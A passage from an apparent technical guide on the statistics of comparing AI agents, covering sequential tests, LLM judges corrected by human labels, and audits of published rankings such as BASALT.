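
Adding more interim analyses soon stops being worthwhile. He, Cro and Billot (2025) found in *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* that most of the saving under both rules comes from the first four analyses.

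Crowdworkers rarely finish exactly 48 comparisons on schedule. An alpha-spending function allows for this by setting how much of the 5% false-positive rate the team may use by each point in the study. The software then recalculates the significance threshold for the number of comparisons actually completed. The 5% limit is guaranteed only if the team doesn't use the results so far to decide when to check them.

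### Betting and confidence sequences

Other methods let the team check the results after every answer. One uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and always bets a fifth of the current amount on A. A win for A multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a draw leaves it unchanged. If the agents are equal, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40. A second gambler does the same for B. The team stops when either gambler reaches 40 units, which keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% however often the team checks.

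The first gambler reaches 40 units if A has 36 wins after 48 comparisons, 62 after 96 or 142 after 240. These requirements are slightly stricter than Pocock's, because the team can stop at any time.

Betting a fifth of the money is best when the true win rate is 60%. When the true rate is unknown, Khosravi and Huo average over several gamblers who bet between 3% and 50% of their money. The size of the bet affects how fast the evidence grows but not the guarantee.

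A confidence sequence gives an interval after every answer, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple version that extends $b_n$ either side of the observed rate:

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\times0.05}{\pi^2n^2}$$

Here $\delta_n$ is the error probability allowed at the $n$th answer, and these probabilities add up to 5% over an endless study. After 100 comparisons the interval extends 26 percentage points either side of the observed win rate, compared with 10 for an ordinary interval. If the observed win rate were 60%, the interval would still include 50% until about 890 comparisons. Sequences based on betting are much narrower. They exclude a win rate once a gambler has made 40 units by betting against it.

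The next table compares plans with about 80% power to detect a 60% win rate. The averages are approximate, and all comparisons are independent.

| Plan | Maximum | Average if A wins 50% | Average if A wins 60% | Average if A wins 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 194 | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 200 | 199 | 159 | 95 |
| Pocock, five looks | 240 | 234 | 156 | 68 |
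| Betting a fifth, capped at 270 | 270 | 265 | 161 | 62 |

If the true difference is the one the team planned for, all three sequential plans need a little under 20% fewer judgements on average than a fixed sample. They save many more when the difference is larger than expected, but Pocock's rule and betting need more judgements than a fixed sample when the agents are equal. O'Brien–Fleming is the safest choice for a team with a tight budget. Betting suits a team that may later find money for more judgements, since the team can continue past the cap without losing the guarantee.

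#### Several agents

Ranking 17 agents this way takes stronger evidence for each pair. Khosravi and Huo describe an existing method for side-by-side comparisons that applies a Bonferroni correction to all 272 ordered pairs. A gambler must then reach 5,440 units instead of 40. Because the gambler's money grows exponentially with the number of comparisons, this 136-fold increase in the threshold requires only about 2.3 times as many comparisons per pair.

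Khosravi and Huo's own method keeps a list of possible orderings of the models and deletes those the evidence contradicts. It also allows a team to stop testing a model once the team can answer a particular question about it, such as whether it is in the top three. But the method requires a separate score for every model on the same items, so it doesn't apply to BASALT's comparisons.

### Sequential comparison of robot control programs

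Robot researchers have a strong reason to stop early, because someone has to reset the scene after every trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for outcomes that are either success or failure. The evaluator first chooses a false positive rate and a maximum number of trials. For each possible number of trials, software then works out which combinations of successes justify stopping, making this set as large as the false positive rate allows.

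The table shows when STEP would have stopped in six comparisons. The false positive rate was 5% for the real robots and 1% for the simulated ones.

| Task | Observed success rates | Trials per side | STEP stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
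| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The spill task compared one program under familiar and unfamiliar conditions, while the others compared two programs. Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per program, compared with 554 and 578 for two older sequential methods. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference between the two programs on the carrot task would require a limit of about 500 trials per program.

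*Beyond Binary Success* extends sequential testing to partial credit, using the same kind of betting as above. On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, its method needed 598 trials with partial credit, while STEP needed 1,280 with only success or failure. On real robots, its method needed 286 trials out of 500 and STEP needed 376.

These savings look much larger than the 20% in the earlier table mainly because the fixed budgets were larger than the easy comparisons needed. A researcher who had planned for a 30-point difference would not have scheduled 500 trials. The savings on real robots are also retrospective, because the researchers ran the trials first and then checked when each test would have stopped.

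Both methods assume independent trials, but the 50 trials in the towel task used only five starting positions, each repeated ten times. The result therefore applies mainly to those five positions.

### When the same raters return

Human judgements violate the independence assumption whenever a rater gives more than one answer. Suppose ten raters share the 240 comparisons in the Pocock plan, and the true win rate for A varies between raters with the standard deviation of ten percentage points used earlier. If the agents are equal, the last look alone has a false positive rate of about 8% instead of 1.6%.

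Betting doesn't solve this. If the ten raters happen to favour A 53% of the time, a gambler who adjusts the bets to the results will eventually reach 40 units, and the team will mistake the panel's taste for a difference between the agents. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) notes that a recent method for human preferences that arrive one at a time also assumes independent data.

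The cleanest solution is to use new raters and new seeds in every batch. At each look, the team treats each rater's win rate as one data point, as in the earlier method for small panels. If the first batch has only ten raters, the threshold should rise from 2.41 to about 2.97.

With betting, the team can place one bet per rater. After the rater finishes, the team multiplies its money by $1+\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the money bet and $D$ is the rater's share of wins for A minus the share of losses. If a different rater makes each comparison and the number of comparisons isn't capped, the study needs about 190 comparisons on average to detect a 60% win rate. If each rater makes five comparisons on seeds that no other rater sees, and the team bets 70% of its money on each rater, the study needs about 49 raters and 245 comparisons.

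A team that has to keep the same panel throughout can use the method in *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026). It estimates the correlation between successive looks from the data and uses it to calculate Pocock or O'Brien–Fleming limits. The method needs enough raters to estimate that correlation well.

### Stopping for futility

A team can also stop because the study is unlikely to find a difference. Suppose A and B are tied at 72 wins each after the third look of the Pocock plan. To reach 139 wins by the end, A would have to win 67 of the last 96 comparisons. Even if its true win rate were 60%, this would happen only about 3% of the time, so stopping saves 96 comparisons with almost no loss of power.

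The calculation should use the smallest difference the team cares about. The observed win rate is too uncertain halfway through a study, and a team that relied on it could abandon a useful agent after some bad luck. *Sequential Analysis* recommends a non-binding futility rule, which leaves the limits for declaring a winner unchanged, so the team may ignore the rule without raising the false positive rate. A claim that the agents are equal still needs an equivalence test.

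### Why an early stop overstates the winner's lead

Under the Pocock plan, A must win at least 33 of 48 comparisons (69%) to be declared better at the first look. If its true win rate is 60%, about 14% of studies stop there in A's favour, and all of them overstate its win rate by at least 8.75 points. At the second look, A still needs to win at least 62.5% of comparisons.

A team that stops early should therefore publish an interval that allows for the repeated looks. The simplest one uses the plan's threshold in place of 1.96, which gives 51% to 86% for 33 wins in 48. For some designs, software can also compute an adjusted estimate, and *Sequential Analysis* recommends reporting it alongside the raw one. Researchers who combine studies need the raw estimates, because the small studies that stopped early get less weight and the larger ones that continued tend to have lower estimates.

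### What to write down before collecting data

The plan should specify:

- the maximum number of decisive comparisons, and either the schedule of looks or the size of the bets;
- the false positive rate, the thresholds and any futility rule;
- which raters and seeds each batch uses, and how the team computes the standard error;
- how the team treats draws, and when it discards a rater's answers;
- which estimate and interval it will publish after an early stop.

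The rule for discarding answers needs particular care, because a team that discards answers between looks at the data, knowing which agent is ahead, could easily push a close result over the threshold without intending to.

The plan should also specify who can see the interim results. *Don't Forget the Psychology in Analyses of Psychological Data* recommends keeping research staff blind to them, either by automating the analysis or by giving it to an independent analyst. In a study of agents, the people who brief and screen raters would learn only whether to collect another batch.

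## Combining automatic judges with human judgements

A language model can compare two recorded episodes for far less than the $4.87 that a BASALT comparison cost in 2022, but its preferences may differ from people's. A team can have the model judge every pair of episodes, have people judge a random subset, and use the human judgements to correct the model's result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that this gives valid confidence intervals however inaccurate the model is, although an inaccurate model saves little human work.

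### Correcting the automatic win rate

Suppose a team has recorded $N$ pairs of episodes by agents A and B. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the automatic judge picks A in pair $i$ and 0 if it picks B. Let $y_i$ be the same for a human rater, who judges only the $n$ pairs in a random subset $H$. The corrected win rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in H}(y_i-f_i)$$

For example, suppose an automatic judge picks A in 66% of 1,000 pairs. Human raters judge 100 of these pairs and pick A in 60, while the judge picked A in 68 of the same 100. The judge overstated A's win rate by eight percentage points on these pairs, so the corrected win rate for all 1,000 is 66% − 8% = 58%.

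If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the human judgements and $\sigma_d^2$ the variance of the differences $y_i-f_i$, the variance of the corrected win rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma_d^2$$

If people judged all $N$ pairs, the variance would be $\sigma^2/N$. The remaining variance arises because they judge only $n$ of them. If the judge and the raters disagreed on 14 of the 100 pairs, the standard error would be 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the human judgements alone.

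With a poor judge, this correction can be worse than ignoring the judge. If it disagrees with raters on 32% of pairs, $\sigma_d^2$ is about 0.32, more than the 0.25 of the human judgements themselves. The solution is to give the automatic verdicts a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p=\bar y_H+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_H)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the human judgements. The best weight is the covariance of the human and automatic verdicts divided by the variance of the automatic ones. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) estimates the weight from the data and finds that the result is essentially never worse than using human judgements alone.

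In the example, the best weight is 0.74. The judge picked A slightly more often in the subset than overall, which suggests that the subset slightly favoured A. The estimate therefore falls from the raters' 60% to 58.5%, with a standard error of 3.6 points.

### How much human work a judge saves

With the best weight, the variance depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human and automatic verdicts, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*:

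$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\right)$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.50, and the 100 human judgements are worth about 183.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, a paper from May 2026, uses an equivalent formula to plan studies. If a study without a judge would need $n^*$ human judgements, a study with one needs

$$n=\frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}$$

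The next table applies this to the 194 decisive comparisons needed to detect a 60% win rate. The agreement rates assume that A and B each win about half of the human and automatic verdicts.

| Judge agrees with a rater | $\rho^2$ | Human judgements, 400 pairs | Human judgements, 1,000 pairs | Human judgements, unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.13 | 180 | 173 | 168 |
| 72% | 0.20 | 172 | 162 | 156 |
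| 82% | 0.40 | 145 | 127 | 117 |
| 85% | 0.50 | 129 | 108 | 97 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 64 | 46 | 39 |

A judge with 85% agreement and 1,000 pairs saves 86 human judgements, or about $420 at the BASALT price. The 68% row is close to a real case in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), where GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. A judge with 68% agreement saves 21 human judgements, or about $100. Recording the 800 or so extra pairs costs $160 at the 20 cents per pair assumed earlier for simulated games, which is more than the 68% judge saves.

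Kim argues that even a modest correlation makes a judge useful. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 made a set of human labels as informative as one about 1.5 times as large, while at 0.2 the gain could be as small as 6%. Arawjo's stricter advice is more practical, because Kim's formula leaves out the cost of building and checking the judge.

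#### Limits on the saving

Disagreement between raters limits how well any automatic judge can predict human judgements. A judge given only the episodes can predict which pairs favour A, but not which rater will assess each pair. The highest possible $\rho^2$ is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from episodes, $V_{\text{episode}}/(V_{\text{episode}}+V_{\text{judgement}})$. If two raters disagree on 40% of pairs, as in the earlier examples, this share is only 0.2, and the team still needs at least 156 of the 194 human judgements even with a perfect judge. To reach a $\rho^2$ of 0.5, two raters must agree on at least 75% of pairs. Averaging several raters per pair raises the correlation, but the team has to pay for the extra judgements.

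Dorner and colleagues prove that when work is scored as right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A team testing a new agent that may be better than any available judge should therefore not plan to save more than half of the human labels.

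### Choosing which episodes people review

People don't have to review every kind of episode at the same rate. Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, which allows different rates:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_i+\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-g_i)\right]$$

Here $g_i$ is the human rating predicted from the automatic one, $\delta_i$ is 1 if a person reviewed episode $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the team selected it for review. If people review one in ten episodes of some kind, each correction counts ten times, because it also stands for nine episodes that nobody reviewed. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The team sets these probabilities itself, so it knows they are right.

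If human ratings have the same variance in every group of episodes and every review costs the same, the cheapest plan makes the review rate in each group proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings in that group. In Kim's example, 1,000 episodes form two equal groups, with a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings without a judge, people need to review 33 episodes from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in all. Using the same rate for both groups takes about 102 reviews. A bad division can add many more reviews than a good one saves. For example, reviewing 150 episodes from the first group and 45 from the second gives the same precision but takes 195 reviews.

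Kim's paper contains no new human ratings. Its numbers are calculated from assumed correlations, motivated by an earlier study in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. The method assumes one human rating per reviewed episode and treats that rating as the gold standard.

The correlation has to come from a pilot, and a small pilot estimates it imprecisely. If 50 pairs give a $\rho^2$ of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.68. A study with 1,000 pairs could need anywhere from 72 to 147 human judgements. Kim suggests planning with a low value of $\rho^2$.

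### Why more automatic verdicts don't remove bias

Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge picks A 55% of the time because A writes longer messages. Collecting more verdicts reduces the standard error but not the judge's bias, so a team that tests the uncorrected verdicts will wrongly declare a winner in about 18% of studies with 100 pairs and in more than 99% of studies with 2,000.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with humans 85% of the time can still misestimate an agent's score by up to 15 points in either direction. If the errors for two agents run in opposite directions, the judge can reverse their order even when they are almost 30 points apart.

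Averaging scores from several automatic judges doesn't remove a bias they share. Arawjo tested this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters gave the topics nearly equal scores (p = 0.47). Six language models from different companies also scored the essays, and their average agreed fairly well with the human scores (0.66, where 1 is perfect). But the averaged model scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points out of 5. Correcting the scores with 30 human-rated essays per topic removed the false finding (p = 0.31). When the correction was repeated with 300 random choices of those essays, a significant difference appeared 3.7% of the time.

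In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on short scales, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is likely because a consistent judge adds so little noise that even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a similar problem when judges read more material. Language models read pairs of correct solutions to easy problems and guessed which came from the more capable model. The researchers used these guesses to predict how the models being judged would perform on harder problems. The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assigning every model the average ability of earlier models. But reading more solutions barely improved the predictions in some cases, and made them worse for mathematics in early 2026. The paper attributes this to systematic errors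 that accumulate instead of averaging out. Panels of judges did little better than one well-chosen judge.

The judges also badly underestimated the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. These predictions concern measured ability, not human preferences, but a judge that has worked well on older agents could fail in the same way on a new kind.

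### A comparison of persona-based judges with people

In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (April 2026), Jung and Na gave 32 language-model agents different personas, such as a retired nurse or a technology executive. Each agent held a separate conversation with the chatbot GPT-5.4 on each of 15 tasks and scored it from 0 to 1. The study also had 43 people hold 86 conversations with the same chatbot, 3 to 10 per task. Scores for the same task differed by an average of 0.201 between two people and 0.188 between a person and an agent. The difference between these averages was not significant (p = 0.38).

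On 13 of the 15 tasks, human and agent scores did not differ significantly after a correction for multiple tests. But the samples were too small for this to be good evidence that the scores were similar. On one of the 13 tasks, three people averaged 0.60 and the agents 0.81. Judging by the spread of the scores, a task with six people, a typical number, had 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.29 or more. People's average score was 0.77 and the maximum was 1, so the agents could not have scored 0.29 higher. Before the correction, six tasks had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

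Jung and Na acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't establish equivalence, and they add an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05. The 90% interval for the gap between human–agent and human–human disagreement is −0.038 to 0.012, so the test succeeds. However, it shows only that agents differ from people about as much as people differ from each other, which can be true of a biased judge. If scores are normally distributed with the reported spreads, agents that scored everything 0.10 too high would raise the average human–agent difference only from about 0.17 to 0.19, still below 0.201.

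A more direct test would compare average scores, which were 0.80 for agents and 0.77 for people. The reported p-value of 0.12 implies that the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 0.06, so the agents would probably fail an equivalence test with the same margin. People also rated only one chatbot, so the study can't show whether agents would rank two chatbots in the same order as people would.

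Averaging all 32 agents gave a reliability of 0.93. This measures how consistently the panel separates the tasks, so a bias shared by the agents doesn't lower it. Thirty-two identical agents without personas reached the same figure. The agents may be more useful for finding faults, since 41% of participants said the agents had found issues they themselves had missed, while 19% said the reverse.

### Conditions for a valid correction

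People have to review a random subset of the pairs, or one with known selection probabilities. If they review only pairs that look difficult, they learn little about the judge's errors on the rest. When raters score agents separately on shared seeds, they should score every agent on the same randomly chosen seeds. Most correction methods also assume that earlier human answers don't influence which pairs the team compares next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the correction to adaptive designs such as BASALT's.

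The team should finalize the judge's model version and prompt before looking at the human-reviewed pairs, and use separate data to improve the prompt. Tuning the judge on the reviewed pairs can make it more accurate on them than on the other pairs, and the correction will then underestimate its errors on the others. Arawjo compares this to adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.

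The judge also needs a separate check for each agent. In a simulated example, Arawjo compared two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews, using a judge that favoured longer text. The briefer version was truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower. Correcting the judge's scores for each version separately, using human scores for 15 outputs from each, changed the estimate to 1.43 points in favour of the briefer version. Applying the same average correction to both versions would have left the 0.08-point gap unchanged. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which for a ranking means at least 30 for each agent.

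The raters have to represent the people whose opinion the team wants to measure, because the correction moves the automatic result towards the raters' opinions. Needing fewer human judgements is not a reason to hire fewer raters, because automatic verdicts don't average out differences in the raters' tastes. The formulas in this section assume a new rater for each human judgement, so a team that reuses raters should resample whole raters and whole pairs, and repeat the correction for each resample.

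## Checking whether a published ranking would survive a repeat

Readers rarely have the money to repeat a published study, but they can often estimate from its numbers whether a repeat would give the same order. The audit has four steps:

1. Count the distinct episodes, raters and decisive comparisons. A paper with 2,000 ratings may have collected them from three people watching 20 episodes.
2. Compute an interval for the difference between the agents, allowing for repeated raters and episodes.
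3. Find the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power. This is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the sample-size formula.
4. Look for selective reporting, such as agents, tasks or questions that the team tried and left out, or a scoring rule it chose after seeing the results.

### BASALT 2021

KAIROS won the 2021 competition with an average score of 0.67, ahead of obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. The fourth team, mina, scored 0.05.

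Shah and colleagues report thousands of comparisons and thank eight people for providing them. If there were 3,000 comparisons, only 600 were decisive, because 80% were draws. That is fewer than three decisive comparisons for each pair of agents on each task. Eight raters are also very few. In the earlier example, eight raters needed to make about 9,400 comparisons of a single pair to detect a 60% win rate.

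For the second step, the typical TrueSkill standard deviation was about 0.7 per task. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the difference between two teams' averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{4}}\approx0.49$$

The true figure may be a little lower than the 0.49 used in the next table, because the organisers divided the waterfall scores by their standard deviation, which was at least 1, and this also shrinks the errors. Even if this removed the waterfall errors entirely, the figure would be $\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{3\times0.7^2}/4$, or 0.43.

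| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.06 | −0.91 to 1.03 |
| First and third | 0.12 | −0.85 to 1.09 |
| Third and fourth | 0.50 | −0.47 to 1.47 |
| First and the organisers' baseline | 0.88 | −0.09 to 1.85 |
| First and last | 1.16 | 0.19 to 2.13 |

The scores can't separate the top three teams, and the gap between third and fourth is only about one standard deviation. The smallest gap the evaluation could detect with 80% power is 1.2 to 1.4, which is larger than the gap between first and last place.

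#### How far to trust the 0.7

TrueSkill's standard deviation is a poor guide to how much the scores would change in a repeat. On the house task, the 11 scores have a standard deviation of only 0.09. Errors as large as TrueSkill's 0.7 would have spread them far more widely, even if all the agents were equally good. Scores barely move when nearly every answer is a draw, even if TrueSkill's standard deviation is large.

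The spread of the scores on each task gives another estimate of the errors. It includes real differences as well as errors, so it is roughly an upper limit on the errors. The standard deviations are 0.55 for the cave, 0.75 for the animal pen, 0.09 for the house and 0.38 for the waterfall (leaving out KAIROS's exceptional result). Combining them gives a standard deviation of 0.36 for the difference between two averages. The gap between first and third is then a third of a standard deviation, and the gap between third and fourth is 1.4 standard deviations.

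Neither estimate accounts for any preference the eight raters shared for one agent's style of play, which would affect that agent's score on all four tasks.

Shah and colleagues write that the top three teams were close together but far ahead of the others, and that a second evaluation might plausibly reorder them. The audit strongly supports the claim about reordering, because with either standard deviation, a repeat would put the three teams in the same order only about 20% of the time, compared with 17% if they were equally good. The claim that they were far ahead is harder to judge. It could be right, but only if the true errors are well below both estimates.

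#### One task and one scoring rule

KAIROS's first place depends on the waterfall task, where it scored 2.81 and the next team scored 0.21. Without that task it would be fourth, with an average just below zero. It would also have come fourth under the scoring rule in the original proposal. An auditor would therefore want to know whether the organisers changed the rule before or after they saw the scores, but the retrospective gives no date for the change. It is much safer to claim that KAIROS made the best waterfalls than that it was the best agent overall.

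The organisers made the result easier to trust in several ways. They published every team's score on every task. They also retrained the leading agents from the submitted code and checked that the new copies behaved similarly. This tests the training but not the judging. Raters separately compared how human-like the agents seemed, and KAIROS won that prize too.

The competition also had a public online leaderboard, with a lottery to encourage people to submit judgements. The final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's, and Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to too few evaluations. The final evaluation wasn't a true repeat of the leaderboard, because the raters differed and teams could change their agents before the deadline. But teams had been using an unreliable ranking to decide what to improve, and the organisers recommended that future competitions make the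 leaderboard accurate or remove it.

### BASALT 2022

The 2022 winner, GoUp, had a much clearer lead. It scored 0.73, followed by UniTeam with 0.13, voggite with 0.06 and JustATry with −0.15. GoUp also had the highest score of any team on three of the four tasks.

GoUp's lead of 0.60 can't be compared directly with the 0.50 gap between third and fourth in 2021, because the two scales differ. The 2022 pool included two expert humans and an agent that acted at random. Their scores widened the spread of ratings, so dividing by the standard deviation shrank the gaps between the other agents. The humans finished about 3.65 points above the random agent. If those were ordinary TrueSkill points, a human would beat the random agent only 73% of the time. If a human would actually win 99% of the time, each published point is worth almost four TrueSkill points, and GoUp's lead is a little over two TrueSkill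 points.

With an error of 0.7 per task, as in 2021, that lead is more than four standard deviations, or nearly three after allowing for the videos that several raters judged. By this rough calculation, GoUp would probably win again.

Second and third place are much less certain. Under the same assumptions, the gap between UniTeam and voggite is about half a standard deviation before allowing for repeated videos. Leaving out the cave task would reverse their order.

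The arithmetic in a published ranking is also worth checking. Milani and colleagues give GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but its four task scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73. The discrepancy doesn't affect the order. KAIROS's ninth place in 2022 isn't evidence of how stable the 2021 ranking was, because the team entered a completely different agent.

### How common weak studies are

Card and colleagues found that 69% of the comparisons in their 2019 survey used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The papers omitted the number of ratings per item for 34% of experiments and the number of workers for 28%, so a reader could not have completed the first step of an audit for those experiments. In their simulations, a study with 100 items needed ten or more ratings per item to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the data had unusually little noise.

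Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) measured power in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* using a large set of human judgements of news summaries. They grouped pairs of summarisation systems by the difference in their ROUGE-1 recall, the percentage of words in a reference summary that also appear in the system's summary. For differences of one to two points, 100 documents gave about 20% power and 500 documents about 50%. Recent studies typically used 50 to 100 documents, which gave 80% power only for differences above five points. Differences in ROUGE are an imperfect proxy for true differences between systems, but the pattern was the same when they grouped the systems by human scores.

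More recent surveys suggest that practice has improved little. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge long generated texts. None used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or tests. Some papers did not report the sample size (15%) or the number of annotators (23%). Among papers that gave these numbers, the median was 170 samples and three annotators.

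If those 170 samples were independent comparisons with no ties, they would be enough to detect a win rate of about 61%. But three annotators are too few to represent a wider population, however many samples they judge.

The survey by Mei and colleagues excludes code generation and is not specifically about agents. *SPHERE* (2025) looked at studies of systems that people work with, which are closer to agents, and found that only five of 39 had more than 30 participants.

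A few papers report their statistical power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which studies whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, reports a power of 0.33 in a standard datasheet, for a comparison of the two best methods based on five expert evaluators. The calculation appears to use the study's own results, which makes the number unreliable, but readers can still take it as a warning not to expect a clear winner.

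*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* is a better example because its power analysis was done before data collection and included the uncertainty from the limited number of simulations. With 300 simulated studies, the estimated power was 0.87 for 60 raters (95% interval 0.83 to 0.91) and 0.92 for 80 raters (0.89 to 0.95).

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

In a study with low statistical power, an observed difference is significant only if it is large. When the true difference is small, most significant results therefore overestimate it by chance.

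Suppose agent A's true win rate is 55%. A short simulation repeatedly draws a random number of wins for A and tests whether each result differs significantly from 50%. The next table gives the exact probabilities that the simulation approaches over many repeats.

| Decisive comparisons | Studies with a significant result | Average win rate when A significantly wins | Significant results that favour B |
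|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 77% | 10% |
| 50 | 13% | 66% | 4% |
| 100 | 18% | 62% | 1% |
| 783 | 81% | 56% | Almost none |

With 50 comparisons, A needs at least 32 wins for a significant result, so the observed win rate is at least 64% in every study that finds A significantly better, even if A's true win rate is lower. With 20 comparisons, one significant result in ten favours the wrong agent. Card and colleagues use the statistical terms Type M (magnitude) error for the first problem and Type S (sign) error for the second.

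The table assumes that each comparison has a new rater. When a small panel makes all the comparisons, the result favours the wrong agent much more often. If individual raters' win rates for A average 55% with a standard deviation of ten points, a panel of three random raters will favour B overall about 19% of the time. With enough comparisons, nearly all of those panels would produce a significant result in favour of B.

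An exaggerated result also makes it hard to plan a repeat. If a team reads that A won 66% of 50 comparisons and uses that figure in the sample-size formula, it will collect 75 comparisons. If the true win rate is 55%, that gives only about a 16% chance of a significant result in A's favour, so the repeat will probably appear to fail even though A is better. A repeat should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters, whatever the first study found.

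Choosing the best of several results exaggerates differences too, even without a significance test. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of an agent against a rival of the same quality, with 100 decisive comparisons for each. The highest observed win rate will average about 58%. If the developer publishes only that result, a reader can't detect the selection from the published interval. Earlier research on Chatbot Arena found that some large developers could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best score.

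In their survey, Card and colleagues checked whether small studies reported larger differences. The differences varied more in small studies, as expected by chance, but the correlation between sample size and effect size was weak and not significant (p = 0.32). This crude check doesn't establish whether selective reporting was common.

### An expert study with 40 pairs

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, a paper from May 2026, introduces EvalAgent, a system that writes tests for other AI agents. In the paper's main human result, experts preferred EvalAgent's tests in 79.5% of comparisons and the alternative in 10%, with ties in the other 10.5%.

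The study covered 20 agents, each with a general and a specific request for tests, which makes 40 pairs. Three experts judged every pair on five criteria, such as the relevance of the measurements and the quality of the code. A win rate of 79.5% can't come from 40 pairs, because that would be 31.8 wins. It matches 159 wins, 21 ties and 20 losses across the 200 combinations of pair and criterion.

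Those 200 verdicts are not independent, because a set of tests with badly written code may also follow its plan poorly, and the same experts judge both criteria. Excluding ties, EvalAgent won 159 of 179 verdicts, or 89%. The next table shows how the interval for that win rate depends on what counts as one independent comparison, assuming that about one in ten is a tie whichever unit is used.

| Unit of evidence | Decisive comparisons | 95% interval |
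|---|---|---|
| Each criterion | 179 | 83% to 93% |
| Each pair | About 36 | 75% to 96% |
| Each agent | About 18 | 67% to 97% |

The study is small, but the difference is large enough that all three intervals are well above 50%. The preference for EvalAgent would very probably hold in a repeat with similar agents and similarly trained experts.

The study was too small to reliably detect a modest difference. As calculated earlier, 40 pairs are enough to detect only win rates of about 72% or higher, even without ties. If the two requests for each agent provide little separate information, that threshold rises to about 80%. Treating all 200 verdicts as independent would wrongly suggest that the study could detect a win rate of 60%. If a new version of EvalAgent beat the old one 60% of the time, a study with 40 pairs would detect the improvement only about 21% of the time.

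More raters would have helped little with these pairs. Any two of the three experts gave the same verdict 97% of the time on average, so a fourth with the same training would probably have agreed with them. The three had completed training and a calibration round, and other experts might agree less. The three also agreed less often on the overall winner, disagreeing in eight of 40 cases.

The 79.5% comes from experts comparing EvalAgent with a system that first plans the tests and then writes them. That system was a reasonable opponent because it is the closest to EvalAgent in design. But a simpler system without the planning step scored 74% against it under an automatic judge, with both using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ties counted as half a win. The human result therefore doesn't show how EvalAgent would do against the strongest alternative.

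### How few votes can change the leader

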